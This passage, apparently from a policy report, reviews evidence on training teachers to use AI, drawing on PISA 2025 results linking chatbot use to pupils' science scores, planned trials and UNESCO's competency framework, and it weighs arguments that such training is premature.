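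Research on teacher training in general is much further ahead. Visscher, Dmoshinskaia and colleagues combined 128 high-quality studies of its effect on pupils' achievement. GAO's *K-12 Education* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office, finds that training generally goes with higher test scores, but that research is mixed on which parts of it matter. This link is a reason to think AI training could help pupils, but it doesn't show that it will. Unlike a course on teaching fractions, a course on chatbots may not bear directly on what pupils are tested on.

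*The Research Is Thin and That's Actually Useful Information* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that a Stanford team reviewed more than 800 papers on AI in schools and found only 20 high-quality causal studies. Those 20 cover AI in schools generally, so even fewer can be about teacher training.

Some reviews have titles that suggest they cover the effects of AI training, but they study something else. Sison combined 11 studies and found a large effect, but on trainee teachers who learned with the help of AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Teacher Professional Development* covers 12 studies of working teachers and includes both training about AI and training delivered by AI. The two are easy to confuse, but practising with a chatbot that plays a difficult pupil may build a new teacher's confidence, as in one study the OECD describes, without teaching them how to use AI in a lesson.

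A trial in Bogotá may soon provide better evidence. Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales (2026), in *Complementing Teachers*, are testing an AI platform that helps mathematics teachers in low-income schools plan lessons for pupils at different levels. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Can an AI Teaching Assistant Improve Student Learning?*, the trial covers 90 schools, 270 teachers and 6,000 pupils, and measures pupils' test scores. It also includes training workshops, so teachers get the tool and the training together, as in Peru.

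Two other projects come closer to testing the training itself. For *Teaching with AI*, American Institutes for Research plans to try out training modules in US public schools in 2026–27 and measure the effects on both teachers and pupils. *Does AI training increase teacher productivity?*, a trial registered for spring 2026, randomly varies what teachers study within an eight-week course, including whether they learn to oversee AI. It could show which part of a course makes the difference for teachers, but not for pupils.

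### Chatbots and pupils' scores in PISA 2025

On 8 September 2026 the OECD published the results of PISA 2025, its international test of 15-year-olds in science, mathematics and reading. More than 760,000 pupils in 91 countries took part, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns*. Pupils who used chatbots for schoolwork scored about 20 points lower in science, on average, than those who did not, according to an article by Schleicher that 박정환 summarises.

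The gap depends on what pupils used AI for. After adjusting for family background, pupils who almost never used it to draft written assignments scored 509 in science, compared with 481 for those who did so almost every day, The Star reports. But pupils who used AI once or twice a week "to help me learn" did about as well as non-users, according to the OECD's PISA chapter *Student school life and beyond*.

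The OECD warns that these gaps do not necessarily mean that AI lowers scores. Struggling pupils may use it more often. Suppose that AI has no effect on scores, that half of all pupils score 530 and the other half 450, and that 80% of the stronger half and 92% of the weaker half use AI. Overall, 86% of pupils would be users, the same share as in PISA. Users would average 487 points and non-users 507, a gap of 20 points.

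Family background doesn't explain the gap, since pupils who never use AI for schoolwork tend to come from poorer homes. Earlier attainment might explain some of it, but PISA tests each pupil only once, so it can't show whether users were already behind.

About six in ten pupils said their lessons had included judging the quality of information produced by AI. Among daily users of AI, those who did this regularly scored 13 points higher in science, according to The Star. This seems to support training teachers to set such tasks, which might protect pupils from the worst effects of AI. For pupils in general, however, the tasks have no average link with science scores once the analysis allows for the background of pupils and schools, according to a note in the OECD chapter. Much of the apparent benefit could arise because better-off pupils are more likely to get such lessons.

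PISA's closest measure of teachers' readiness comes from school principals, who were asked whether their school had the skills, time and devices to teach digitally. In many countries pupils did better in better-prepared schools, but this difference, too, disappears after allowing for social background. The measure covers digital devices in general, so it is a poor test of AI training.

It is also hard to tell from country comparisons whether training teachers in AI improves learning. Singapore and Korea, which had high AI training rates in 2024, score above the OECD average in science. So do Japan and Estonia, where pupils use AI less often for schoolwork. All four had strong results before chatbots existed.

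### What good training should contain

UNESCO published its *AI competency framework for teachers* in September 2024, too late to affect TALIS. It has five areas: a human-centred mindset, the ethics of AI, the basics of AI and its applications, teaching with AI, and using AI for teachers' own professional development. Each area has three levels, "acquire", "deepen" and "create", which makes 15 competencies. A teacher at the first level might recognise the risks of a tool and use it for a simple task, while one at the third might adapt tools or develop new ways of teaching with them. A course of about two hours, like Singapore's compulsory modules, could hardly take a teacher past the first level.

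In its PISA chapter, the OECD suggests training and resources for teachers as one way to help pupils engage critically with AI. Its *Digital Education Outlook 2026* (2026) warns that teachers who rely heavily on AI for marking, feedback or planning could lose their professional skills. If so, good training would have to cover which tasks to keep doing without AI.

Teachers in AI4T wanted the course to be more practical. In France, 80% were satisfied with the online course itself, but only 31% with its practical value for their work. Some found it too theoretical, and teachers asked for examples from their own subject and year group. Paris and colleagues suggest a common module on the basics followed by modules for particular subjects, such as AI tools for teaching geometry. This seems a sensible response to the gap between mathematics and language teachers, but won't help much in subjects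 without suitable tools.

### Training teachers before the tools have proved their worth

Some researchers think training teachers in AI is premature. Kirschner, in *Efficient ≠ Good*, objects that people promote AI in education with great confidence and little or no evidence, and that producing text quickly is not the same as teaching well. If the tools prove useless or harmful, training will have helped to spread them. The companies that sell the tools often provide the training. Walker (2026), in *Interpreting and Enacting AI Professional Development*, studied a compulsory 14-month programme at one school in Latin America and notes that schools often hire outside companies for AI training and give teachers little say in it.

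The usual reply is that pupils are already using AI. In a survey of 5,000 pupils aged 13 to 19 in ten European countries in spring 2026, 79% had used AI for homework, but only 47% had received guidance on using it. Of the pupils whose teachers gave no guidance, 36% got AI to do assignments for them, compared with 18% of those who had guidance. 박정환 takes these figures from the think tank ThinkYoung. They are based on pupils' own accounts, and teachers who give guidance may differ in other ways from those who don't. Even so, a teacher who knows nothing about chatbots will find it hard to set homework that pupils can't get a chatbot to do.

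This is a good argument for teaching every teacher what AI does badly and when pupils should work without it, but a much weaker one for training them to use a particular product or to use AI more. Governments can also start training teachers while they test whether it helps pupils. A ministry that can't train all its teachers at once could draw lots to decide which schools go first, as AI4T did, and compare pupils' results before training teachers in the other schools.
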